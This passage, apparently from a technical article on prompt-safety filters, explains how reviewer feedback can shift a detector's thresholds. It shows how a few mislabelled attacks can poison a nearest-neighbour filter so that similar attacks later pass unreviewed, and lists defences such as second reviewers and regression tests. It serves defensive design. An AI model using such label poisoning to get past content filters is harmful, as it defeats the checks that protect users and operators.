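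Even correct labels can distort the thresholds, because reviewers see only unusual inputs. Suppose a benign-side detector has 999 calibration examples and rejects 1% of benign prompts. The operator then adds 100 rejected benign prompts to the calibration set. The new threshold is the eleventh-highest of 1,099 scores. About 109 of those scores lie above the old threshold, so the threshold rises and the detector rejects only about 0.1% of benign prompts. The wider benign region may also let in more attacks.

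The operator can avoid this by refitting the detector on reviewed abstentions and setting the threshold on a random sample of recent traffic. The sample should include inputs that the filter passed and inputs that it blocked. Otherwise nobody reviews those verdicts, and the operator never learns which were wrong.

Wrong labels are more dangerous because an update can make them permanent. If reviewers see 200 similar attacks and mislabel 10% of them as benign, those 20 prompts are enough for a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 10 to include that kind of attack in the benign region. If the harmful-side detector doesn't recognise the attack, later copies pass without review, so reviewers get no further chance to correct the mistake.

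The guarantee from Goldwasser and colleagues still holds if an attacker adds correctly labeled training examples. But a single wrong label can break the proof, because the correct rule may no longer fit all the training data. An operator can require a second reviewer before a label changes the benign region, and limit how many examples any one account or template contributes. The operator can also test each update on fixed sets of known attacks and ordinary prompts before it goes live, and keep the old version if either error rate rises.
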